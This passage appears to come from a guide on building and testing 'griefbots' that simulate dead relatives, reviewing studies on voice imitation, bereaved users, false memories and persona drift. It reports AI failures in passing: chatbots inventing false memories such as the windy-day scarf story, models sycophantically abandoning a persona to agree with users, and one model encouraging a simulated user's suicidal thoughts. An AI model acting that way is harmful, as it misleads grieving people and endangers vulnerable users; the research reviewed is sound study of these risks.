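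Software may also reject a simulation for the wrong reason. It may detect signs of machine writing that Irene's friends would not notice, such as an unusually varied vocabulary. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations used more varied vocabulary than the people they imitated, in all three kinds of text. Two of the verifiers rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, and Zeng and Nini suspect that these programs were partly detecting machine writing.

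Owen can check for this by having the same base model imitate someone else, such as Petra, from the same amount of text. If the verifier rates the imitation of Petra as close to Irene's letters as the imitation of Irene, the simulation has learned nothing distinctive about Irene's voice. He should first put all the texts into the same format. In Gupta and Ishihara's study, a classifier told the six models and the human writers apart with about 87% accuracy, relying heavily on contractions. Several contractions appear twice in the study's list of telling words, presumably because some writers use straight apostrophes and others use curly ones.

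Readers who don't know the author judge how good the writing is rather than how much it sounds like the author. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, ordinary readers cited flow and clarity to explain their choices, while trained writers cited narrative voice, imagery and syntax. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that ordinary readers barely agreed about which prompted imitation was closer to an author's style. If Irene's letters are hard to follow, a simulation that writes more clearly is less like her.

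A language model could judge the voice in place of human readers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to name the author of a single text without searching the web. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of 91 stories by writers it had reported not knowing. A model may therefore be a fair judge of a famous columnist's voice from memory, but it would need Irene's letters beside the text because it has no memory of her. A model may also reject the simulation's letter only because it detects that a machine wrote it. In the same study, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts while wrongly flagging about one human text in 10,000.

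### The Dennett test and TwinVoice

An early test with expert readers used the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on his works and asked both him and the model ten philosophical questions. They took four answers per question from the model without selecting the best ones. Readers then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Twenty-five experts on his work picked it 51% of the time, according to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023). Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did little better than guessing.

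GPT-3 is obsolete, but the result is still a reason for caution. Experts who had spent years with Dennett's ideas chose a machine's answer about half the time. They were judging philosophy, where a wrong answer can sound like a new thought in a way that a factual error, such as a wrong nickname, would not.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo et al., 2025) divides imitation into six abilities. Three concern what the person would say: opinion consistency, memory recall and logical reasoning. The other three concern how they would say it: lexical fidelity (word choice), persona tone (attitude and manner) and syntactic style (sentence structure). The models read someone's history, taken from Chinese social media, Telegram chats or novels, and picked that person's real reply from four options. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 76% of the time and GPT-5 71%. On the social media posts alone, they scored 54% and 47%.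 Averaged over all the tests, models did best on word choice and opinions and worst on tone and memory.

For a human baseline, three annotators answered 50 of the social media questions. They averaged 64%, and their majority vote was right 66% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5 on the same questions. That is a difference of three questions, far too small to show that people are better. The annotators were strangers who had read the same history as the models, so their score measures how well a careful outsider can do, and someone who knows the person well, such as a sister, might do much better.

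Picking a reply is also easier than writing one. When the models wrote their own replies, GPT-5 rated their closeness to the real ones from 1 to 5, and no model averaged more than 2.13. GPT-5's own replies scored highest, which raises some doubt about the ratings, but they agreed with the human annotators' ratings almost as well as those agreed with each other. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

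### The Personal Imitation Game

Unlike these tests, the Personal Imitation Game, designed by Wellyanto and colleagues, lets a judge who knows the subject talk with the subject and an impostor at the same time. The judge enters a chat room with the two players, labelled X and Y, and after at most ten minutes has to say which is the real person. The players discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the judge can't identify the subject by asking what they gave each other for their birthdays.

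Ten groups of three friends played first, with no machine involved. Everyone took each role once, and the winning side received money. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. Their average confidence was 86% when they were right and still 72% when they were wrong. Close friends know what to look for, but they are also better at posing as each other. The closest group got all three of its rounds wrong, while the next two closest got all of theirs right.

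Most groups relied on only four of the twelve kinds of clue the researchers identified: vocabulary, small typing habits such as emojis and typos, how diligent the writer seemed, and how sociable the writer seemed. Judges seldom mentioned values or response times.

The machine player imitated the lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning and drew on his archive of 434,085 messages, of which he had written 39%. For each reply, the software retrieved 50 passages and combined them with his autobiography, his scores on a personality test and a description of his writing habits. The description helped with words such as "ok2", Indonesian slang that he often uses and that the model had treated as a typo. The software waited at least ten seconds before replying and typed at 40 words a minute.

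Twenty of his friends, all men who had known him for 2 to 13 years, took part without knowing that one player was a machine. In one round the machine competed against a friend who was also posing as the author, and in another against the author himself.

| Players | Judge's choice | 95% interval | Probability of a result at least this uneven by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real person and a friend | The real person in 17 of 30 rounds | 39–73% | 0.58 |
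| Machine and a friend, both posing as the author | The machine in 7 of 10 rounds | 40–89% | 0.34 |
| Author and machine | The author in 13 of 20 rounds | 43–82% | 0.26 |

None of these results differs reliably from chance. The study therefore doesn't show that the machine imitates the author better than his friends do, nor does it show whether his friends can tell the machine from him.

The rounds are also hard to compare. By the third round, the judges had already read the machine's messages in the first. The author had to answer two chats at once in the third round, while each copy of the machine had only one. He had also built the system and chosen the judges from among his friends.

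Of the seven judges who mistook the machine for the author, five said they had relied on its writing style. Other judges thought the style was overdone. One complained of "the overuse of emojis", another noticed the same greeting three times in the same format, and a third said that the author did use "let's gooooo", but at the end of a conversation. When a judge called the machine incompetent, it didn't push back, though the author would have. It once brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no reason, and it ignored a mention of New Orleans, where the author and a friend had been to a bachelor party. When asked afterwards, six of the twenty judges said they had suspected an AI, but none of them mentioned its timing.

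### How many rounds a test needs

The distinguishing advantage measures how much better than guessing the judges do. If a is the share of rounds in which they pick the real person,

distinguishing advantage = |2a − 1|.

The advantage is 1 minus Brunet's resemblance score, so a perfect imitation scores 0. For 13 correct choices out of 20, a is 0.65 and the advantage is |2 × 0.65 − 1|, or 0.30. In the game between friends it was 0.13. The advantage doesn't apply to the round between the machine and a friend, because neither was the author.

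The vertical bars matter because judges can be wrong more often than chance. If they pick the real person only 35% of the time, the advantage is again 0.30. They can tell the two apart but mistake which is which, perhaps because the simulation uses the subject's catchphrases more often than the subject did.

With few rounds, the advantage is misleadingly high because any departure from 50% correct counts as an advantage. Judges who guess in all 20 rounds will seldom be right in exactly ten, and their advantage will average about 0.18.

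To find out how many rounds a test needs, choose the accuracy a that it should be able to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting it, called 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of rounds is then about

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))]² / (a − 0.5)².

For a = 0.65, this is (0.98 + 0.40)² / 0.15², or about 85 rounds, more than four times as many as the machine played against the author.

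| True accuracy of the judges | Distinguishing advantage | Rounds needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 0.50 | 29 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 85 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 194 |

A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that friends can't tell a company's simulation from the person. Even if judges were right in exactly half of 85 rounds, their true accuracy could still be as high as 61%, an advantage of 0.21. The formula also assumes that the rounds are independent. Ten rounds with one judge give less information than one round with each of ten judges, because a judge who spots the simulation's habits in the first round will look for them in the next nine.

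### A protocol for acquaintance judges

A living subject can play the Personal Imitation Game, and if the subject has died, judges can compare passages of writing instead. The numbers here suit a family that can find eight willing people.

1. Choose eight judges who exchanged letters or messages with the subject, and take them from the audience named in the target specification. When Wellyanto and colleagues built early versions from family chats alone, the result was polite and reserved, and one that retrieved only from Tinder was aggressively flirty. A colleague would be a poor judge of either. Leave out the builder and anyone who supplied material, and analyse close mourners separately, since grief may change what they accept.
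2. Add a few strangers as a control. If they find the real passages as often as the acquaintances do, everyone is probably noticing machine writing.
3. Pick 24 held-out passages of 80 to 150 words that no judge has read, half on everyday matters and half on opinions. This rules out letters the judges received themselves. Someone other than the builder writes a neutral summary of each and leaves out facts that would give the answer away.
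4. Recruit a human impostor, such as an old friend who knew the subject's writing well. The impostor reads the same sample letters as the simulation, and both write a passage from each summary. A small prize for fooling the judges helps.
5. Put all the passages into the same format and discard any that copy whole sentences from the samples.
6. Show each judge 24 pairs. Each pair has the real passage and one imitation, in random order, with the simulation's in 12 pairs and the impostor's in the other 12. Swap these for half the judges, so that every passage faces both rivals. Tell the judges that some passages come from software.
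7. For each pair, the judge picks the real passage, says how sure they are, and underlines the words that decided it. Judges don't talk to each other until everyone has finished.

This gives 96 judgments of the simulation and 96 of the impostor. Suppose Irene's friends correctly pick her real passage 62 times against the simulation and 72 times against the impostor. The distinguishing advantages are 0.29 and 0.50. Her friends can tell the simulation from Irene, because guessing would rarely produce 62 or more correct answers out of 96. The simulation's passages seem more like hers than her old friend's do, but a gap of ten judgments could easily be chance. Owen should also look at each judge separately, in case one very observant friend accounts for most of the 62.

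Owen can use the underlined words to decide what to repair. If five judges marked the cheerful sentence that ends the simulation's passages, he could instruct it to stop, but that may not work. The prompt in the Personal Imitation Game forbade repeated messages, and six participants still noticed repetition. Replacing the sample letters with ones that end abruptly, as Irene's usually did, might work better. He will then need new passages for the next test, and preferably some new judges, because the first eight now know roughly what to look for.

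## What bereaved users accept as faithful

The protocol for acquaintance judges analyses close mourners separately, because grief may change what they accept as faithful. Mourners usually know best how the dead person talked, but they have the strongest reasons to want a griefbot to work. If Petra reports that the simulation is exactly like her mother, Owen has to decide how much weight to give her judgment. Two small studies from 2026 can help him. One observed people talking to a griefbot for the first time, and the other interviewed people who had used theirs for at least a month.

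### Sixteen first conversations

Manning, Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested griefbots on 16 people who had lost a relative or friend (*Designing Conversations with the Dead*, 2026). Each participant wrote a brief description of the dead person's character and way of talking. The researchers had no letters, messages or recordings. During a video call, a researcher pasted the participant's messages into ChatGPT (GPT-4), lightly edited the replies and copied them back. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. Participants knew they were talking to a simulation.

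Each participant spent about 20 minutes with each of two versions, in random order. One wrote in the first person as the dead relative, which Morris and Brubaker call reincarnation. The other was a narrator, something like a family archivist, who described the relative in the third person, which they call representation.

Participants generally preferred the griefbot to speak in the first person. One woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the griefbot for keeping the promise. But one participant found the first person "almost too real", and another thought the narrator was closer to her grandmother, who used to talk at people rather than with them. That resemblance was a coincidence, since the researchers hadn't known this about the grandmother.

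Several participants addressed the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it had introduced itself as speaking about that person. Nobody made the opposite mistake. Earlier sections recommend having the simulation step out of character and hedge in the third person, but this confusion weakens that safeguard. Petra may still take a third-person guess as her mother's word, so the simulation should also state plainly that the records don't cover the question.

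When participants explained why a reply seemed right or wrong, they talked mostly about wording, tone and rhythm, a pattern Manning and colleagues call "affect over fact". One man's griefbot had his stepfather's background right but used a greeting that his stepfather would never have used. After that, the man said, "that's not him anymore". A woman accepted the Spanish endearment "mija" and decided to overlook other endearments that her grandmother would never have used. A third participant complained that the replies were so long they read like emails.

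The griefbots contained hardly any facts that the participants hadn't supplied, so participants had few chances to credit them for getting a fact right. Participants also asked about things they had never known, so they couldn't have spotted a wrong answer. The study is good evidence about what makes a griefbot feel authentic, but it can't show how a mourner would react to one that had the right tone and got many facts wrong.

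It does suggest that a mourner's objections are better evidence of faithfulness than her approval. The man who rejected the greeting had years of his stepfather's greetings to compare it with. Another participant was struck by the line "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it had come from, but almost any caring older person might have said it. If Petra tells Owen that her mother never called her "sweetheart", he should take that seriously, but when she says a reply is exactly like her mother, he should ask which words made her think so.

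Mourners don't accept every part of a simulation as faithful. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos describe a daughter who uploaded pictures and videos of her mother to a commercial service. She thought the voice and face were right but missed her mother's "quirks and foibles".

### Researchers who simulated themselves

People who aren't grieving can react quite differently to a simulation built from little material. In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) tried four commercial services for about two days each, using their own data to avoid the risk of harming bereaved people.

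| Service | What the researchers supplied | What they got back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almaya | 20 recorded memories | Their own recordings, arranged in chapters |
| HereAfter AI | 20 recorded memories | Their own recordings, within the app's fixed categories |
| Séance AI | WhatsApp messages and emails | New text, formal after the emails and full of emojis after the WhatsApp messages |
| You, Only Virtual | The same messages, plus long voice notes | New text and speech, often generic, in an inconsistent voice |

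The services that generated new text filled the gaps with whatever the user had given them. One researcher described herself to You, Only Virtual as "a funny and kind person" who loved her family dearly, and the service kept repeating those phrases. *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* (Nieto McAvoy, 2025) gives an example in which the user writes that the dead person was always encouraging and supportive, and the griefbot replies with a promise of "encouragement and support". A mourner might feel recognised by replies that a researcher sees as echoes of the user's own words.

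Séance AI asked for the date and cause of death but then avoided the subject. When the researchers raised it, the chatbot called the death "a bit foggy" and suggested talking about something cheerier.

Sometimes a service generated a false memory. The researchers could recognise it as false at once because the simulations were based on their own lives, but a mourner often can't tell.

The trial is limited because both researchers already had reservations about these products and tested versions from autumn 2024. Newer models probably sound less stilted. That could make matters worse for a family with few records, because users can at least tell from stiff, repetitive replies that the service has little to work with.

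The researchers noticed that they changed their tone in the archive recordings depending on which relative they imagined listening.

### How regular users shape the simulation

*Remember You*, a Fudan University study, interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for one month to two years. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance, so most had to create the character themselves. One woman wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend met and fell in love. A man listed his dead friend's favourite phrases. Others copied the dead person's voice from old recordings, which took a lot of time and technical effort.

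When a reply seemed wrong, users seldom gave up. Some corrected it directly, like the woman of 40 who wrote, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." More often, people gently interrupted and moved the conversation on. Some excused the mistake. One man put his simulated uncle's lapses down to age, since "it was normal for him to forget things", so he could take a software error as evidence that the simulation was accurate.

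Users' corrections can make a simulation more faithful, because users know things that no record contains. But users also correct what they dislike, which can make the simulation less faithful. The woman who corrected her simulated father said that her real father had been stubborn and stern, and that she would "gradually forget" those traits because she didn't want him to be like that. If she keeps correcting the simulation, it will probably lose those traits too.

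Small corrections add up. Suppose that 20% of Irene's letters to Petra were sharp, and that the simulation starts with the same share. If Petra objects to sharp replies, and her objections remove a tenth of the remaining sharpness each month, the share after n months is

0.20 × 0.9ⁿ.

After a year it is 0.20 × 0.28, or just under 6%. Petra never asked for a gentler mother, and each objection may have seemed fair to her at the time. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism can work without a change of model or a software fault, unlike the technical drift covered in the next section.

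Users' own memories changed as well. One participant found that her vague memories of her grandmother grew stronger through the chats. The Fudan researchers point out that the software keeps repeating what the user supplied, so she rehearses those episodes more than the ones she left out. Over time, some users also began sharing their present lives with the simulations. One man showed his simulated grandfather new photographs of their village and described it as "a continuation of the relationship". When a conversation turns to new material, the model has to make up the grandfather's replies.

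### The windy day

The participant with the scarf, mentioned in the first section, was a 29-year-old woman who had used Doubao for six months to simulate her maternal grandmother. The reply to her photograph described a very windy day when she had wrapped the scarf around her grandmother's neck instead of wearing it herself.

She told the interviewers that she didn't seem to remember this, and asked whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up.

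SmarterArticles concludes that she had no way of finding out. That goes further than the paper, which doesn't report whether she asked her mother or anyone else who might have been there. Even without a witness, part of her question can be answered, because the simulation's information about her grandmother came from what she had given it. Unless she had once typed in the story herself, the model made it up, perhaps starting from something visible in the photograph, and it could have matched the real day only by luck.

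The paper shows that a fluent reply made her doubt her own memory. That doubt could lead to a false memory, but the paper doesn't report that she came to believe the story.

### Ward's argument about memory

The philosopher Helena Ward names this danger in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (*Philosophy & Technology*, November 2026). According to SmarterArticles, Ward says mnemonic distortion happens when a simulation misrepresents a dead person and the user absorbs the error into their memory of that person.

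In Ward's explanation, some replies repeat what the dead person wrote, some extend it, and some are invented, but all appear on the same screen in the same voice. Ward calls this boundary conflation and compares it to a biography of an author the readers know well. Much of the book matches what they already know, so they also trust the parts that are new to them. If some of those parts are invented but not marked as such, the readers have no reason to doubt them.

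Ward adds that people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, that they think a source that responds to them is more capable than a static one, and that grief can cloud judgment. Users who want only company can be misled too. Someone who asks her simulated father about today's news just to hear his voice still comes away with a belief about what he would have thought.

In Ward's biography, the familiar parts make the false ones convincing. A better imitation of a person's voice could therefore make an invented memory more dangerous, so a builder who improves the voice should test the facts again.

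### Photographs and family stories

One objection to Ward is that people have always reshaped their memories of the dead. Families keep the photographs in which everyone is smiling, and relatives embellish stories as they retell them. As PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* explains, the brain fills gaps during recall with expectations and outside information, which then become part of the memory. Ward accepts this and claims only that simulations carry a distinctive risk.

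Experiments give the claim some support. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes an experiment in which 200 volunteers looked at 24 images and, a few minutes later, saw either the same images or versions that AI had altered or turned into video. People who saw the unaltered images again formed a few false memories, but those who saw any kind of AI-altered version formed significantly more. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. Those interviewed by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group.

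In both experiments, the researchers planted errors about things that participants had seen minutes earlier. The results show that people absorb false details from AI, but not how often a griefbot supplies them or whether they can displace a twenty-year-old memory of a grandmother. Old memories may resist false details better because people have gone over them often, or less well because much of the original detail has faded.

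The comparison with photographs supports Ward. An album can mislead by what it leaves out, but it doesn't invent an event when the granddaughter asks about the weather. The uncle is a harder case because he does invent things, but he tells his story in his own voice. His niece knows that he exaggerates, and she can ask how he knows or check with her aunt. The scarf story came in the grandmother's voice, so it looked like the testimony of someone who had been there. The closest older parallel is probably a medium at a séance, and few people would consider a medium harmless to memory just because relatives also exaggerate.

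Other philosophers also think conversational AI differs in kind from traditional memory aids. Telakivi argues that it is more like a partner in remembering, and Buben suspects that these systems encourage people to replace the dead and not just remember them. But a simulation can also help Petra do the remembering herself, by asking what she remembers about the lake cottage and leaving the answer to her. Ward agrees that the risk depends on how the system is designed.

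The main weakness of the case is that it lacks measurements of how memories changed. The Fudan researchers asked users whether they thought the conversations had influenced their memories. Someone who has fully absorbed an invented memory can't report it, because she can't tell it from a real one, and the question may have led others to suspect a change. A better study would have mourners write down thirty memories before they start, do so again a year later, and search the saved chats for the source of anything new. A comparison group who spent the year with the letters and photographs would show how much memories change without the chats.

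### What is known about effects on grief

Most of the Fudan participants said their griefbot gave them emotional relief. One compared it to a crutch. Another had felt guilty for thinking her suffering grandmother would be better off dead. After talking to the simulation, she felt forgiven, although she knew it wasn't real. Some went to the griefbot because friends had lost patience. When one woman spoke of her grandfather's death, a friend told her that what's done is done.

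Neither study can show whether griefbots help people recover, which is different from giving them relief. The studies didn't compare users with mourners who had no griefbot, or measure grief before and after use.

| | Colorado | Fudan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 16 | 26 |
| Ages | 22–50 | 17–40 |
| Time with a griefbot | About 40 minutes | 1–24 months |
| Grieving for a grandparent | 10 | 13 |
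| Grieving for a partner | 0 | 1 |
| Grieving for a child | 0 | 0 |

(Manning and colleagues describe a couple of their participants' losses inconsistently, so the Colorado figures may be slightly off.)

The most important limitation of these studies is who their samples leave out. No participant was over 50 or had lost a child, and the only one grieving for a partner had lost a boyfriend. The Fudan study recruited on social media, where people already discuss digital mourning, and required at least a month of use, which excluded anyone who hated the griefbot and quit early. The Colorado participants had all agreed beforehand to talk to a simulation of someone they had lost. People willing to do this may be a minority. *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age.’* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey in which most Canadians said they wouldn't turn to such a chatbot after losing a partner.

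Many participants in both studies worried about dependence, though those in Colorado worried mostly about other people becoming dependent. One woman feared for her brother, who was still asking "How could she do this to me?" months after a death. She thought he could become addicted to looking for the reason because "no answer would ever be enough". A generative simulation could invent a different reason for him every night.

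Practical Ethics' *On grief and griefbots* (2023) describes grieving as the brain updating its model of the world, in which the dead person is still around, to fit memories such as the funeral. In theory, a simulation that answers every evening might slow this down. But mourners have long kept up a bond with the dead by talking to graves and photographs, and many psychologists consider such bonds a normal part of grief. Mistakes may even help. Some Fudan users said that a wrong answer reminded them that they were talking to software. If so, a more accurate griefbot could be harder to stop using.

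The Fudan researchers consider the long-term clinical effects of griefbots unclear. Lindemann would classify griefbots as medical devices, which would require companies to prove that the bots do no harm and that they help people with prolonged grief, a condition in which intense grief doesn't ease with time. That requirement seems right for a product sold as a treatment, but it wouldn't cover most of the Fudan participants, who made their griefbots with an ordinary chatbot.

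### Scoring comfort and fidelity separately

Owen should ask Petra how she feels about the simulation, because a griefbot that distresses her has failed however accurate it is, but he should keep her answer out of the fidelity score. Suppose she rates how comforting she finds four replies about the past, from 0 to 10, and Owen checks each reply against the letters and diaries without seeing her ratings.

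| What the reply described | Petra's comfort rating | Irene's records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irene singing to Petra during a power cut | 9 | Nothing about it |
| How Irene met her husband | 8 | Agree |
| Who taught Irene to swim | 7 | Contradict it |
| What Irene thought of Petra's first job | 3 | Agree: she thought it beneath her |

The average comfort rating is 6.75, but the records support only two of the four replies. The most comforting reply has no source, and the least comforting is accurate. If Owen merged the scores, or let the software learn from Petra's ratings, the simulation would sing more, criticise less and score higher without becoming more faithful.

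The power cut needs a separate mark, because its absence from the archive doesn't mean that it never happened, and Petra may remember it herself. Owen can have a second program compare each statement about Irene's past with the archive and attach either the source or a note that there isn't one. The note should appear beside the sentence, since Petra can't tell from a general warning at the start of the chat which sentence to doubt. She may still remember the song and forget the note, so the specification should require the simulation to decline open questions about the past, which is safer than relying on notes alone. The notes would then cover any unsourced statements it still makes.

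Owen should also store Irene's own records, what other people have said about her, and the saved chats separately. If retrieval searches them all together, the simulation can retrieve the invented song from a chat a month later, treat it as a source, and repeat it to Petra. If they are separate, the simulation can use the chats to follow Petra's news but take facts about Irene's life only from Irene's records and from corrections that Owen has checked.

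Each correction should include the name of the person who made it, the date and the original reply. Owen can then sort the corrections by what the records show.

| Petra's correction | What Owen finds | What he does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "She never called me sweetheart." | No "sweetheart" in any letter | Removes the word |
| "She was never sharp with me." | Eleven sharp letters to Petra | Leaves the tone alone and logs the request |
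| "She hated the sea." | Nothing either way | Asks Daniel, without telling him what Petra said |

If Petra finds the sharp replies too painful, Owen can still soften them for her. He should record this in the specification as a change made for Petra, and run the fidelity tests on the unsoftened version. If Lia decides to talk to the simulation when she is 18, she can then use that version, which portrays her grandmother as the letters do.

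## Keeping the simulation the same through long use and new models

If Lia waits until she is 18 to talk to her grandmother's simulation, it may already have been running for years, and its answers may have changed even if nobody has altered Irene's letters. This drift has three main causes. A long conversation can pull the simulation out of character, but only until that conversation ends. Memories saved from one conversation can affect all later ones. A new base model can change all of the simulation's behavior at once.

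Nobody seems to have published a study that follows one simulated person for years. The Fudan researchers interviewed people who had used a griefbot for up to two years, but didn't test the griefbots' answers during that time. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of a companion chatbot for 14 days, though the chatbot wasn't simulating anyone. Most experiments on drift last a single conversation, often with a second language model playing the user. Claims about years of use are therefore inferred from much shorter tests.

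### Drift within a conversation

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that in 2024 Li and colleagues had copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds. Much newer models drift too.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reviews the proposed explanations for persona drift. Li and colleagues suspected that the persona prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. To choose each word, a model gives different weights to different parts of its input, a process called attention. A 1,000-word persona prompt makes up half of the input after 1,000 words of conversation, but only 5% after 19,000. Attention isn't simply proportional to length, but a longer conversation adds text that can draw attention away from the prompt.

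Models also tend to agree with the user, because their training rewards replies that people like. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who are suddenly "cured" after a few exchanges. Irene thought Petra's first job was beneath her, but a simulation of Irene might accept it after Petra defends it twice.

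The remaining explanation is that the model falls back on the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. As the conversations went on, each model's scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and towards its own scores without a persona. The models also got worse at reproducing the character's style and background knowledge. They hadn't run out of room, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's longest conversation used 87,000 tokens of its 1,000,000-token limit.

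The model drifted out of character faster when the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe, than when the user interviewed the characters about themselves. Questions about a character's life presumably cue the model to stay in character. If so, the simulation of Petra's mother would drift more when Petra asked for help with a tax form than when she asked about the lake cottage.

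Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant inside the model. While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues recorded these in three open models, first while the models answered as themselves and then while they played 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

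v = average activations as the assistant − average activations as the characters.

The further a reply's activations lie along v, the more the model is acting as the assistant.

The researchers then had the models talk to simulated users without any persona prompt. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. They moved especially far when users confided distress or asked for a particular writer's voice. People often confide distress to griefbots, which are always prompted to use a particular person's voice. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

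The models in one study started in a persona and drifted towards the assistant, while those in the other started as the assistant and drifted away from it. Neither study simulated a real person, but together they suggest that a griefbot may turn into an assistant during a long practical chat and into a different character during a painful one.

Lu and colleagues also found that drift can happen quickly. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So one upsetting message may change the simulation's next answer, and a test with only calm questions would miss this.

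*Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) simulated real people in meetings of an American appeals court, a Virginia school board and a New Zealand district council. Merrill and Srivastava trained a classifier to recognise each judge, board member or councillor from their words, then compared its accuracy on the first and last tenths of each simulated meeting. With prompting alone, accuracy fell by 18, 10 and 4 percentage points for the three models. After fine-tuning on real transcripts, it fell by 5 points for the first model, rose by 10 for the second and fell by 9 for the third.

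Fine-tuning seems to have helped two of the three, but the uncertainty on some of these changes is as large as the changes. The models also received only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, far less text than a griefbot would normally receive.

### Reminders and consistency training

The simplest remedy is to remind the model who it is supposed to be. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played invented students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. After every four messages, AI judges scored how strongly the student's symptoms showed, from 0 to 54.

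| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when the score had shifted | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| The whole persona prompt, at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| The whole persona prompt, when the score had shifted | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| A specific correction, when the score had shifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

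Another model wrote the specific corrections. It compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a few sentences about what to change. These corrections worked far better than the other reminders, but the test favoured them because the model that wrote them saw the scores for the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success. The study also had no real students for comparison, and a real student might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation went on.

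Owen could adapt the method by giving a second model a list of Irene's habits, taken from her letters, and having it check the simulation against the list every few replies. It might instruct the simulation to stop ending replies with a question, because Irene rarely did. Owen should leave a few habits off the list and see whether the simulation keeps those too.

Lin and colleagues tested a different kind of reminder, a short description of the persona that a second model rewrites every ten turns. They used the eight characters from *Persistent Personas?* in conversations of 100 turns. With the rewritten description, AI judges gave the characters an average of 4.48 out of 5 for fidelity, compared with 3.61 with a fixed prompt. In a second test, the characters played Werewolf, a party game in which they accused each other and argued. The rewriting reduced drift for three models but not for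 Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some programs summarise the early part of a long conversation to save room, but this doesn't reliably restore the original persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 169 such summaries in long coding sessions, where the persona was the coding assistant's own, and found almost no change in drift on average. Starting a new conversation is safer because the builder then controls everything in the input.

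Abdulhai and colleagues trained the model instead. They had Llama 3.1 8B play invented patients, students and chat partners, while another model judged whether each line fitted the persona. The consistency score is the share of lines that did:

consistency = lines that fit the persona / all lines.

Reinforcement learning then changed the model's weights to make high-scoring lines more likely. Scores rose by 59% in open conversation, 38% for patients and 21% for students, and stayed high as conversations got longer.

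A later test makes this method look less promising. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) questioned eight groups of simulated people, including Character.AI's versions of real public figures. They asked each one ten basic questions, then 40 follow-ups that built on earlier answers, then the first ten again. None of the groups was as consistent overall as 63 real people questioned the same way. The two fine-tuned groups, one of them from Abdulhai and colleagues' work, came last. The comparison isn't quite fair, since five of the other groups ran on a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. Still, a company that advertises consistency training should show results on a test it didn't train for.

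Lu and colleagues' own remedy, activation capping, changes the activations h while the model writes:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the reply's position along the assistant direction, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, the program moves a reply at 3 up by 2 and leaves a reply at 6 where it is. This method cut harmful replies to hostile prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. It would be wrong for Irene's simulation because it holds the model to the assistant. A builder with an open model could try to hold it to a direction computed from Irene's letters instead, but Lu and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

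### Memory, and errors present from the start

Many simulations save a summary of each conversation and add it to the input of later ones. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether this changes a simulated person's values. They simulated about 1,200 real respondents to the World Values Survey, describing each by demographic details and a position on two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Each simulated respondent had an average of about six arguments with others, on subjects such as the retirement age, and took the summaries of its earlier arguments into the next.

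| Model | Showed the assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
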